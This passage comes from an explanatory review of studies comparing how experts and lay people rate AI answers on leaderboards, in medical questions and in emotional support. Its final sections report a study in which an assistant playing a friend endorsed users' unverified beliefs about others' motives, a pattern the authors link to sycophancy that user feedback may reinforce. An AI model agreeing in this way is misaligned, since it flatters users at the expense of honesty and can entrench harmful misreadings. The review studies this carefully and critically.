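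More recent leaderboards have recruited domain experts. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *MedArena*, a version of Arena for clinicians, and verified the credentials of those in the United States. Between March and November 2025, 357 clinicians cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. Over 84% of those who gave their credentials were physicians. The clinicians asked their own questions, such as which antipsychotic to give a patient with delirium and long QT, a heart-rhythm problem.

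Among the ten models with enough votes for the main ranking, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came first with a rating of 1128, followed by GPT-4o with 1103. Their ratings are too close to say with confidence which ranks higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated 865, so GPT-4o would be expected to beat it about 80% of the time. GPT-4o finished 122 points ahead of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's rating by 46 points and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 50, but most of the ranking stayed the same.

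Clinicians explained 153 of their votes. About a third of the explanations mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. One clinician noticed that a model had misidentified an abnormality in a microscope image of brain tissue, an error few lay voters could have caught. Yet half of the votes took 55 seconds or less, too little time for much checking. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians could also prefer an answer that is wrong but persuasive.

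*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI models by votes on their answers to questions about scientific literature. It began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and later also accepted votes from the public. By January 2026, the site had 20,832 votes and 47 models. OpenAI's o3 led with 1151 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 1126 and GPT-5 with 1123.

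Some models did much better in one field than in another. GPT-5.1 scored 1161 in natural science but only 996 in the humanities and social sciences. Much of that gap could be noise, because GPT-5.1 had only 200 comparisons across four fields. The ratings of o3, which had 1,076 comparisons, ranged only from 1118 to 1185 across fields.

SciArena's voters also responded to citations differently from users of Search Arena, a general-purpose site for models that search the web. Zhao and colleagues added citations to the Bradley-Terry model to see how they affected an answer's chance of winning. A positive coefficient means that citations of that kind raised that chance.

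| Kind of citation | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant (on SciArena, also contradictory) | −0.154 | 0.27 |

Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as relevant ones on Search Arena, but hurt it on SciArena. This would make sense if researchers check whether a citation supports the claim, while ordinary users mostly notice that it is there. But the voters may not account for the whole difference, because the two sites also differ in their questions and in how they present answers, and a language model classified SciArena's citations.

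Neither MedArena nor SciArena collected lay votes on the same answers, so neither can show that a model rose or fell because experts were voting. Comparing their rankings with Arena's wouldn't show this either, because the sites also include different models.

### Voters or questions?

Arena's expert leaderboard shows the clearest reversal in rankings. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the general ranking of 139 models on December 1, 2025 with a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users.

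Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were practically equal in the general ranking, with 1465 and 1460 points. On expert prompts, Grok fell 25 points to 1440 and Opus rose 85 to 1545, which raised Opus's expected win rate against Grok from 49% to 65%. Several versions of GPT-4o lost 29 to 39 points, and some of Google's open Gemma models lost up to 70. "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, gained a median of 15 points, while the others lost a median of 9.

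LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. That may be right, but the analysis doesn't report how many votes or voters it included, or whether anyone checked the voters' credentials. According to Arena, the expert leaderboard filters by prompt. Because the person who writes a prompt also votes on the answers, selecting expert prompts changes both the questions and the voters. Opus may have gained because experts noticed strengths that other voters missed, or because it answered hard questions better in ways anyone could see.

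The choice of questions can by itself greatly change how far one model leads another. Chiang and colleagues had the same automated judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won about 97% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53% on recommending and rating films. Those win rates correspond to leads of almost 600 and about 20 Elo points. With so few prompts per topic, the exact figures are unreliable, and human voters might have produced a smaller difference.

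Arena's operators built a harder leaderboard without recruiting any experts. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how they scored a million prompts on criteria such as specificity, domain knowledge and complexity, then ranked the models again using ordinary users' votes on the hardest 20% or so.

Thinking models may do well on expert prompts for a similar reason, since reasoning should help most with hard problems, whoever votes. But experts don't always favour the same kind of model. MedArena's clinicians preferred GPT-4o to o1, perhaps because about a third of their questions asked for medical facts or evidence, where longer reasoning may add little.

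The score difference between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 changed by 110 points between the two rankings. Different voters could produce a change that large, since the Berkeley students widened GPT-4 Turbo's lead by about 65 to 170 points on identical answers, but different questions could too.

To separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the voters, researchers could collect questions from experts and from ordinary users, then have both groups vote on the answers to all of them. If Opus gained on the experts' questions whichever group voted, the questions would explain the gain, whereas a gain that appeared only when experts voted would be due to the voters. None of these leaderboards has done this. One drawback is that most votes would then come from people who hadn't asked the question.

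## Do patients and physicians rate the same medical answers alike?

Several medical studies show patients and physicians the same answers to the same questions. This avoids a problem with the expert leaderboards, which changed the voters and the questions at the same time. Most of these studies also include replies by human physicians for comparison with the AI's.

### Replies on public forums

Much of this research builds on a study by Ayers and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They gave ChatGPT 195 questions that physicians had answered on Reddit. Licensed health professionals compared the two replies to each question without being told who had written them. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations (95% confidence interval, 75% to 81.8%), as He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Physician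 Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*. They also rated ChatGPT's replies higher for quality and empathy, according to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*.

The interval makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is, because the 585 evaluations weren't independent. Three evaluators judged each of the 195 pairs of replies. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, add that the evaluators had also co-authored the study and didn't assess factual accuracy. ChatGPT's replies were also much longer, with a median of 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians' replies.

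Lay people shared the professionals' preference. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) randomly selected 65 of the same questions, with the original replies, and recruited 1,454 American adults online. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers labeled each reply as written by a physician or a chatbot, but some labels were false.

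| Reply | Empathy | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's, presented as a physician's | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT's, presented as a chatbot's | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician's, presented as a physician's | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician's, presented as a chatbot's | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

Participants rated ChatGPT's replies higher than physicians', regardless of who they thought had written them. Believing a physician was the author raised ratings by 0.12 to 0.36 points, while reading ChatGPT's text instead of a physician's raised them by 0.82 to 1.07. These participants were probably more attentive than most, because Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but excluded those who failed an attention check, misremembered the supposed author or couldn't summarize the question.

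Eleven trained students coded 13 features of each reply on a three-point scale, without knowing that a chatbot had written any of them. The replies differed most in how hurried they seemed, averaging 2.42 for physicians and 1.11 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT scored higher for encouraging follow-up (2.71 against 1.61), active listening (2.41 against 1.56) and collaborative language (2.37 against 1.42). It also offered more reassurance and biomedical information. Physicians were slightly more directive, and the two used equal amounts of jargon.

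Nearly all of these are visible qualities, and none of the codes measured whether the information was correct. Length may explain many of the differences, since a 200-word reply has more room for reassurance and clear steps than a 50-word one. The coding therefore can't show whether participants would still have preferred ChatGPT if the physicians had written longer replies.

One question came from a 28-year-old who feared having aortic coarctation, a narrowing of the body's main artery, and had read that people live to 35 on average if it is untreated. The physician explained that this figure described people who never get treatment, and that because the person had no symptoms, they had probably escaped the serious complications. ChatGPT's reply acknowledged the person's anxiety, described the condition and its surgery, and advised them to trust their healthcare team. Both replies were kind,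 but the physician's addressed the person's fear more closely.

For *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024), Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues had patients and physicians in Germany rate the same replies. They took 100 questions from an online forum where a panel of specialists answers patients, and in August 2023 they put these questions to GPT-4, instructing it to write as a physician would. The raters were 64 patients, recruited mainly at a hospital, and 15 physicians. Each physician rated replies in their own specialty. Nobody told the raters which replies were ChatGPT's.

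Both patients and physicians preferred ChatGPT's replies to those of the forum's specialists. Patients rated ChatGPT's replies 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and 4.04 for usefulness, compared with 2.70 and 2.98 for the specialists' replies. Physicians also found ChatGPT's replies more useful, and rated them 4.49 for empathy, compared with 3.07 for the specialists'. They rated ChatGPT higher for correctness too, by 4.51 to 3.55, and saw potential harm in about 5% of its replies, compared with 16.6% of the specialists'.

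Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* that, in some earlier studies, both physicians and consumers overwhelmingly preferred chatbots' text.

### Stronger human replies

The Reddit and German studies compared ChatGPT's answers with replies that physicians had posted on public forums. These short replies fairly represent what people get there, but not the best answers physicians can write.

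*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a harder comparison. The human answers came from a popular Chinese question-and-answer book that dozens of specialists had contributed to. The book covers inflammatory bowel disease, a group of chronic illnesses that includes Crohn's disease. In September 2023, the researchers put all 263 of its questions to GPT-3.5, then the free version of ChatGPT. Three specialists and three patients compared the answers.

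ChatGPT's advantage almost disappeared, with the six raters preferring its answer in 48.4% of 1,578 comparisons. Neither the specialists nor the patients saw a significant difference in overall quality, though both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete. The researchers also helped ChatGPT by giving it up to three hints when it misunderstood a question. For instance, Chinese patients with bowel disease often use the general word for "hormone" to mean steroid drugs.

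Patients had helped doctors write the book's answers to 20 of the questions, mainly those about psychological problems. For these questions, raters clearly preferred the human answers. The difference could be due to the subject, but people who have lived with a disease may also know what a newly diagnosed patient needs to hear.

Physicians also did better against chatbots on a paid consultation platform in China. In August 2023, a study by He and colleagues put 239 questions about autism from the platform to GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Three senior physicians chose the original physician's reply 46.9% of the time, GPT-4's 34.9% and ERNIE Bot's 18.3%. The two chatbots together got 53% of the votes, so it isn't clear how the physicians' replies would have done against GPT-4 alone. The raters considered the physicians' replies slightly more useful than GPT-4's and about as correct, but less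 empathic, with an average empathy score of 3.13 against 3.64.

Krichevsky and colleagues found the most one-sided preference for physicians. They used 70 questions that hospital staff, nearly all physicians, had sent to a German drug information centre between June and October 2023. Most were about a particular patient, for example whether two of the patient's medicines could interact. The centre's staff typically took 30 to 120 minutes per reply, and a senior physician approved each one before it was sent. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in German.

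The three evaluators, labeled "beginner", "advanced" and "expert", were all physicians who co-wrote the study, so even the "beginner" was not a lay rater.

| Evaluator | Preferred the human reply | Found an error in ChatGPT's reply | Found an error in the human reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner: hospital resident, 1 year of experience | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced: hospital resident, 4 years | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
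| Expert: clinical pharmacologist, 23 years | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The evaluators agreed almost perfectly on which reply was better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94), but much less on which replies contained errors (0.49). The pharmacologist found the most errors in both kinds of reply, though the resident with one year of experience found more in ChatGPT's replies than the resident with four years. Some of the errors they counted in human replies were omissions. ChatGPT's worst mistakes were more basic. It described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

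The evaluators recognized ChatGPT's replies 98.6% to 100% of the time, so prejudice against AI could have influenced their ratings, but it would hardly explain such plain errors. ChatGPT's replies were again much longer than the physicians', with medians of 186 and 77 words, so length alone doesn't win over physicians. Since the study had no lay raters, we don't know whether patients would have preferred the longer replies, but they would probably have missed errors such as calling tazobactam a sedative.

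The three studies used different questions and human replies from the forum studies, and two of them used GPT-3.5. They still show that a chatbot's high win rate partly reflects whose replies it was compared with, whichever group is rating.

### Inaccurate and harmful advice

Patients and physicians may both prefer an assistant overall but disagree about which of its answers are dangerous. In the German forum study, physicians flagged 16 of GPT-4's 100 replies as potentially harmful. They gave these replies an average of 3.84 for correctness and 3.93 for usefulness, compared with 4.62 and 4.59 for the rest. Patients rated the 16 replies as highly as the others for usefulness and empathy.

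Armbruster and colleagues call this alarming. They note that recognizing the harm took specialist knowledge, such as the fact that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer. But the patients were never asked about harm. Three specialists had read each reply, and for 15 of the 16, only one saw any potential harm, so a patient who noticed nothing wrong agreed with the other two. The physicians' lower ratings are also less informative than they seem, because whoever flagged a reply also rated its correctness and usefulness.

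In Yan and colleagues' study, the three specialists considered the book's answers more accurate than ChatGPT's, while the three patients considered ChatGPT's more accurate. The specialists' preference was statistically weak (p = 0.02), and Yan and colleagues dismissed a similar result for empathy (p = 0.03) because they had run many tests. The specialists also co-wrote the study and may have recognized answers from a well-known book in their field, which the patients had not read.

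The patients may have inferred accuracy from thoroughness. Across all six raters, accuracy and completeness scores for ChatGPT's answers had a correlation of 0.76. Someone who can't check a claim might reasonably assume that a more thorough answer comes from a better-informed source. That assumption holds for most human experts, but a language model can write a thorough answer about almost anything.

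*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) had larger samples of lay raters. GPT-3, the oldest model in any of these medical studies, answered 150 questions from HealthTap, an online service where registered physicians reply to patients. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on these ratings, the researchers classified 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

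| Lay participants' rating | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | HealthTap physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the physicians' answers. Length can't explain this, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The physician said no, because the condition usually comes from a collapsed lung and is usually treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A lay reader could easily mistake GPT-3's answer for sensible caution.

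The evidence for overtrust is nevertheless weaker than the study's title suggests. An answer could be classed as "low accuracy" without any physician calling it wrong, because three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough. The physicians also apparently knew that they were judging AI answers, which seems to have affected their verdicts. In a follow-up, three of them rated the AI's answers as less accurate than the HealthTap physicians' answers, but six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Lay participants who rated GPT-3's answers as a whole about as highly as physicians' answers therefore largely agreed with the physicians who rated them blind.

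Lay participants also rated the high-accuracy answers better than the low-accuracy ones on every measure in the table, but the differences were small. 87% of participants accepted answers that physicians doubted, compared with 95% for answers that physicians endorsed, so lay approval gives little warning that an answer may be wrong.

### Messages from cancer patients

Patients are sometimes at least as hard to please as physicians. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained 4,257 written consultations from 17 Chinese oncologists. They gave the patients' messages to GPT-4 in May and June 2024, then had two panels rate its replies and the original ones. One panel had three oncologists. The other had 20 people in treatment for cancer, two of whom rated each consultation.

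The researchers divided the consultations into two types. They classed 2,364 as patient education, in which someone wanted a symptom or test result explained. The other 1,893 involved medical decisions, such as which treatment to choose.

| Share of replies | Education: physicians | Education: GPT-4 | Decisions: physicians | Decisions: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate, according to oncologists | 95.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
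| Fully complete, according to oncologists | 93.6% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| At least moderately complete, according to patients | 84.3% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 64.7% |
| At least moderately trustworthy, according to patients | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| Great or excellent empathy, according to oncologists | 6.4% | 76.2% | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Great or excellent empathy, according to patients | 61.6% | 56.8% | 70.3% | 16.9% |

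Patients trusted GPT-4's explanations as much as those of the oncologists who had written the original replies. However, they rated about half of GPT-4's replies about decisions as at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the oncologists' replies. The specialist panel rated 97% of GPT-4's replies about decisions and 98% of the oncologists' as fully accurate.

The errors that specialists found can't explain why patients distrusted GPT-4's decisions in particular. The specialists found more errors from GPT-4 than from physicians in both types of consultation, but the gap was wider for education (7.6% against 5.0%) than for decisions (3.1% against 2.0%). Bai and colleagues report that only the gap for decisions was statistically significant. That is hard to reconcile with their own counts, which provide stronger evidence for the gap in education.

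A more plausible explanation is that GPT-4 knew less about the patients. Many had been seeing their oncologist for some time and didn't repeat their history in a message. If a patient complained of nausea, the oncologist could consider whether chemotherapy was responsible, while GPT-4 might only suggest a change of diet. That advice can be medically correct without addressing the decision the patient faces. Specialists rating accuracy might not mark it down for this, but someone with cancer might notice immediately.

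The two panels also meant different things by completeness. Specialists looked for clinically important omissions, while patients judged whether a reply addressed everything the person asked, so a reply could seem complete to the specialists but not to the patients.

Empathy is the only quality that both panels rated on the same scale, and they disagreed sharply about it. In education, specialists saw great or excellent empathy in 76% of GPT-4's replies and only 6% of the physicians'. Patients slightly favoured the physicians in education and favoured them by 70% to 17% in decisions. Bai and colleagues suggest that the specialists credited GPT-4 for words of comfort and lifestyle advice, whereas patients may have struggled to find the important information in its long replies. The paper does not report asking the patients about this.

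These patients found the oncologists' answers more empathic than GPT-4's, whereas lay raters found ChatGPT's replies to forum questions in the United States and Germany more empathic than doctors' replies. One reason could be that the oncologists were often writing to people they knew. The patient panel was also small, and each member judged over 400 consultations, so fatigue or the habits of a few people could have affected the result. In Yan and colleagues' study, patients reportedly found doctors' answers more empathic too, but the averages for all six raters slightly favoured ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

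### Thumbs-up ratings from patients

In all of these studies, people rated answers to someone else's questions. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from people who had asked the questions themselves. The researchers built ten chatbots for patients in Germany, each covering one rheumatic disease. The chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and were supposed to answer only from German clinical guidelines. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the chatbots gave 6,291 answers. Users rated 2,671 of them and gave 92.9% of those a "like".

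Two experienced rheumatologists rated 100 randomly selected answers, and the researchers used their ratings to prepare an automated judge that assessed all 6,291. It classified 79.1% as fully correct, 14.9% as partially correct and 6.0% as incorrect. Its correctness ratings agreed fairly well with each rheumatologist's.

The study doesn't match users' ratings with verdicts on the same answers, but users' reasons for clicking "dislike" give some indication of how often they objected to errors. Of the 190 dislikes, 125 were for answers that users found insufficient. Even if the other 65 were all objections to errors, users objected to errors in only 2.4% of the answers they rated. That is less than half the share that the automated judge considered incorrect, even without counting the answers it considered partially correct. The answers that users rated may have been better than average, though,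 and the automated judge also made mistakes. For example, it classified 11 answers as potentially unsafe, but both rheumatologists agreed with it about only one of them.

Users did catch some errors. One answer, reflecting an outdated guideline, stated that no JAK inhibitor (a type of anti-inflammatory drug) was specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. A user pointed out in a comment that two of these drugs, Rinvoq and Xeljanz, are approved for it. The user was anonymous and could have been a clinician, but people who have lived with an illness for years often know a good deal about its treatment, so their knowledge can overlap with a specialist's even if they have no medical training.

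Users may also have "liked" answers they didn't believe. Among 602 people who completed a separate survey, 84.1% agreed that the answers were easy to understand, but only 67.3% found them trustworthy.

### Where the groups part

Patients and physicians agree most about general explanations, such as what a condition is or what a test result means. Both tend to value complete answers and often prefer a chatbot's answer to a physician's answer of only a few lines. They disagree most about decisions on a particular person's treatment, where patients were far more sceptical of GPT-4 than oncologists were. This finding comes from a single study, so it may not hold for other diseases or countries.

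Lay approval seems to be a poor guide to whether a medical answer is accurate or potentially harmful, as one would expect of qualities that experts are better able to check. But the direct evidence is weaker than the studies' conclusions suggest. The most convincing test would be to show patients answers that most of a blinded panel of physicians had judged clearly wrong, and none of the studies did this. The groups differ less predictably on empathy. Lay raters and physicians both found ChatGPT's answers more empathic than those of physicians on public forums, but the cancer patients and oncologists disagreed about how empathic the same replies were.

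The models in these studies range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all well behind the best assistants of 2026. Newer assistants may make fewer of the mistakes described here. Lay ratings would then mislead less often, even if patients were no better at noticing the mistakes that remained.

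## Do lay raters notice when emotional support reinforces a harmful view?

Emotional support can go wrong in ways that nobody can look up, unlike a medical error about a drug, which a specialist can point out. For example, someone might tell an assistant that a friend cancelled dinner because she secretly despises them. The assistant could comfort them, suggest that the friend was ill or busy, or agree that she despises them. Agreeing may feel as kind as the other replies, but the assistant can't verify the friend's motives, and the person could end a friendship over a misunderstanding.

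In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay raters notice when an assistant's emotional support reinforces a harmful view. They measured how often a recent assistant does this, then compared what lay raters and clinically trained raters saw in the same answers.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to write a rubric of nine items. For each item, a grader decides whether an answer does a certain thing at all and, if so, rates how strongly from 1 to 4. The items fell into three groups whose scores tended to rise and fall together:

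| Group | What the items cover | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | Accepting the person's feelings, calming them, affirming their worth | "It sounds like you felt hurt and disappointed." |
| Reframing | Offering another interpretation, explaining a psychological pattern, disputing a judgment of blame | "Is it possible there might be other reasons they responded that way?" |
| Endorsing | Presenting a guess about motives or the future as fact, agreeing about who is to blame, intensifying the emotion | "They clearly don't respect you." |

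Endorsing had almost no correlation with soothing (0.04), so warm answers were no more likely than cold ones to endorse the writer's view.

The 2,991 posts came from Reddit forums for venting and for asking advice. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post three times: once with no special instructions, once as a close friend of the writer and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two automated judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers, and the researchers averaged their scores. Compared with the answers written without a role, the scores changed as follows, in standard deviations:

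| | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both the friend and therapist roles made the answers more soothing. The friend role also made them endorse the writer's view more and reframe it less, while the therapist role did the reverse. These shifts were modest. The friend presented a guess about motives or the future as fact in 13 more answers per 100 than the therapist, and agreed with the writer about blame in 7 more. The friend's answers were no more likely to intensify the emotion, so the extra agreement usually came in a calm tone.

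Adjusting for length widened the gap in endorsement between friend and therapist from about 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations, so length doesn't explain the difference. The gap was wider for venting posts than for requests for advice.

### What the lay raters caught

Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme graded 60 of the answers without knowing which role the model had played. Chi and colleagues also recruited 94 American adults through Prolific, who didn't know that a model had written the answers. Each read one post and its three answers, filled in a simplified version of the rubric, and rated how helpful and desirable each answer was. About three people rated each answer, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

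Both trained raters marked the same 30 instances of endorsement, and the lay majority caught 18 of them. That is a sensitivity of 60%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unmarked. The lay majority's specificity for endorsement was 86%. To see what the two figures mean together, suppose that the trained raters had also agreed that endorsement was absent in 70 other instances:

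| | Trained raters: endorsement present | Trained raters: endorsement absent |
|---|---|---|
| Lay majority: present | 18 | 10 |
| Lay majority: absent | 12 | 60 |

In this example, the lay majority marks 28 instances as endorsement, 18 of them correctly. Of the 72 it leaves unmarked, 12, or one in six, contain endorsement. A lay verdict that an answer is free of endorsement would therefore provide only a little reassurance.

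Sensitivity usually comes at the expense of specificity. *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?* explains this for medical tests, where the result for borderline patients depends on an arbitrary cut-off. For example, if Chi and colleagues had counted an instance as soon as one lay rater marked it, the lay raters would have caught at least as many endorsements but raised more false alarms.

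This trade-off matters for one of the study's conclusions, which is that lay raters find endorsement especially hard to identify. Their results for the three groups were:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 145% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 147% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 146% |

Someone who marked instances at random would have a sum of about 100%. For example, a person who marked 30% of them would catch about 30% of the real cases and correctly leave about 70% of the others unmarked. The lay majority's sum was higher than that, and about the same for all three groups. They caught more soothing than endorsing mainly because they more readily marked answers as soothing, even when the trained raters saw no soothing.

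Other results do suggest that endorsement is harder to judge. Individual lay raters barely agreed with one another about it, with an intraclass correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.29 for soothing and 0.27 for reframing. One lay person's rating of endorsement is therefore very weak evidence about an answer, though a majority vote is somewhat informative.

The 60% figure is also uncertain. The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75%, which is probably too narrow because it treats the 30 instances as independent. Each instance is one rubric item in one answer, and three of the nine items concern endorsement, so the 30 instances could come from as few as ten answers.

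### Equally helpful

The lay raters gave the friend's answers an average of 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness, the therapist's 2.78 and the answers without a role 2.73. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat the friend and the therapist as equivalent if they differed by less than half a point. The estimated difference was 0.10, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27. Desirability ratings were similar too.

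The raters identified the role correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing, and were best at recognising the therapist. They apparently noticed a difference in manner but didn't find one kind of answer more helpful than the other.

Preference training on such ratings would do little to discourage the friend's extra endorsement, but it wouldn't clearly encourage it either. However, Chi and colleagues relate endorsement to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily, which user feedback may reinforce.

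Comparing the friend and therapist roles only indirectly tests whether people like endorsement. Many pairs of answers probably endorsed the writer's view to about the same degree, even though the researchers chose the sample to include both high and low endorsement scores. A more direct test would compare the helpfulness ratings of answers that clearly endorsed the writer's view with those of answers that clearly did not.

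### How reliable were the trained raters?

Sensitivity and specificity are only as meaningful as the verdicts that define the real cases. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* notes that researchers increasingly call such verdicts a "reference standard" rather than a "gold standard", because they may be open to doubt. Here, two people gave the verdicts. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing but only 0.40 for endorsing (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64).

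Chi and colleagues avoided the most disputed cases by counting only the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. But a third trained rater might also have missed some of the 30. Lack of training would be a plausible reason for the lay raters' misses if that rater had caught 25, but if the rater had caught only 19, the problem would be that endorsement is hard for anyone to judge.

The average lay score for endorsement agreed with the average trained score about as well as the two trained raters agreed with each other (0.41 and 0.40). This comparison somewhat overstates how well the lay raters did, because averaging cancels out some individual errors. Closer agreement with the trained average was possible, since the automated judges reached 0.63 and 0.65.

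The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement. It says that an answer endorses a guess about someone's motives only if it presents the guess as fact. Yet the lowest score for endorsement is for an answer that repeats the guess and makes clear that it is the writer's own view. Two graders could therefore follow the instructions and still disagree about whether such an answer counts. If both trained raters counted a few of these answers, lay raters who didn't count them were not really overlooking a danger.

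### Is endorsement harmful?

The 12 endorsements that lay raters missed were not necessarily harmful, because the graders recorded whether an answer agreed with the writer, not whether the writer was mistaken. One of the rubric's examples of endorsement is "That was unfair and disrespectful," which is a reasonable thing to say to someone whose employer has refused to pay their wages. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can be right for someone who has been treated badly, and that tentative agreement can build trust.

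The argument for harm rests partly on an analogy with co-rumination, in which friends repeatedly discuss the same troubles and sometimes end up more distressed. The study didn't follow anyone to see whether endorsement made them feel worse or damaged their relationships. It also covered only the first reply to each post, whereas a conversation with an assistant can last weeks. Repeated agreement could entrench a view that a single reply would barely affect, but a longer conversation could also give the assistant more chances to question that view.

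The lay raters were judging replies to strangers' problems, whereas users read replies to their own. Someone already convinced that a friend despises them may see a reply that says so as stating the obvious rather than endorsing their view. The raters also had a checklist of what to look for, which ordinary users do not. For both reasons, users may notice endorsement less often than the raters did. But users also know things that no rater can, such as how the friend has behaved for the past ten years, and may sometimes have good grounds for the view that the assistant endorses.

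### Young people and professional advisers

Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026), in *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, asked the broader question of which answers young people and professionals prefer. They took 36 questions from ung.no, a Norwegian government website where professionals answer anonymous questions from teenagers, and had GPT-4 answer them in May 2023. The raters were 123 pupils aged 16 to 20 and 31 of the psychologists, social workers and other professionals who write for the site. Each read two questions, with one answer by ChatGPT and one by a professional, without knowing which was which.

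The young people rated ChatGPT's answers significantly higher for relevance and utility. The professionals' ratings of ChatGPT's answers and their colleagues' answers did not differ significantly for relevance, utility, clarity or validation (whether an answer acknowledged the person's feelings).

The evidence that the two groups disagreed is weak. The study could easily have missed a preference among only 31 professionals that it would have detected among 123 pupils. When Skjuve and colleagues compared the groups directly, none of the differences remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. The closest was in the utility of ChatGPT's answers, with a p-value of 0.013 against a threshold of 0.0125. The groups' recommendations didn't differ significantly either, with 52% of the pupils favouring ChatGPT and 19% the professionals, compared with 42% and 35% of the professional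 raters.

The comments show a clearer contrast. 84% of the professionals mentioned at least one problem with an answer, compared with 49% of the young people. The largest difference concerned answers that were too long, too detailed or hard to understand, which 61% of professionals and 16% of young people complained about. Some complaints about ChatGPT in particular were:

| Complaint about ChatGPT's answers | Professionals | Young people |
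|---|---|---|
| Too factual | 23% | 9% |
| Difficult words and expressions | 16% | 4% |
| Mentioned or suggested a medical diagnosis | 13% | 2% |

The complaint about diagnoses is closest to Chi and colleagues' concern. One professional objected that an answer "pathologizes the sender", meaning it treated an ordinary difficulty as an illness. A worried teenager might accept that interpretation, and few of the young raters objected to it. But only four of the 31 professionals (13%) made this complaint, and none of the four rating scales covered this risk.

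Training is only one possible reason for the professionals' comments. They worked under the site's guidelines, which ChatGPT had not been told to follow, and Norwegian rules restrict how much individual health advice they can give online. ChatGPT could offer the specific techniques that 43% of the young people praised, while a professional might have left them out to comply. The professionals may also have recognised the style of their own site.

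The professionals identified no incorrect statements in ChatGPT's answers, so young people's preference for it isn't evidence that they were misled by bad advice. However, the researchers had excluded questions about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and sexual abuse to protect the pupils, and these are the subjects on which bad advice could do the most damage.

### Dismissive replies

Support can also fail by dismissing a person's feelings. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowd workers and language models judged 200 text conversations in which one person tried to support another. People, not AI assistants, wrote all the supportive messages. The experts were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar, all of whom co-wrote the paper.

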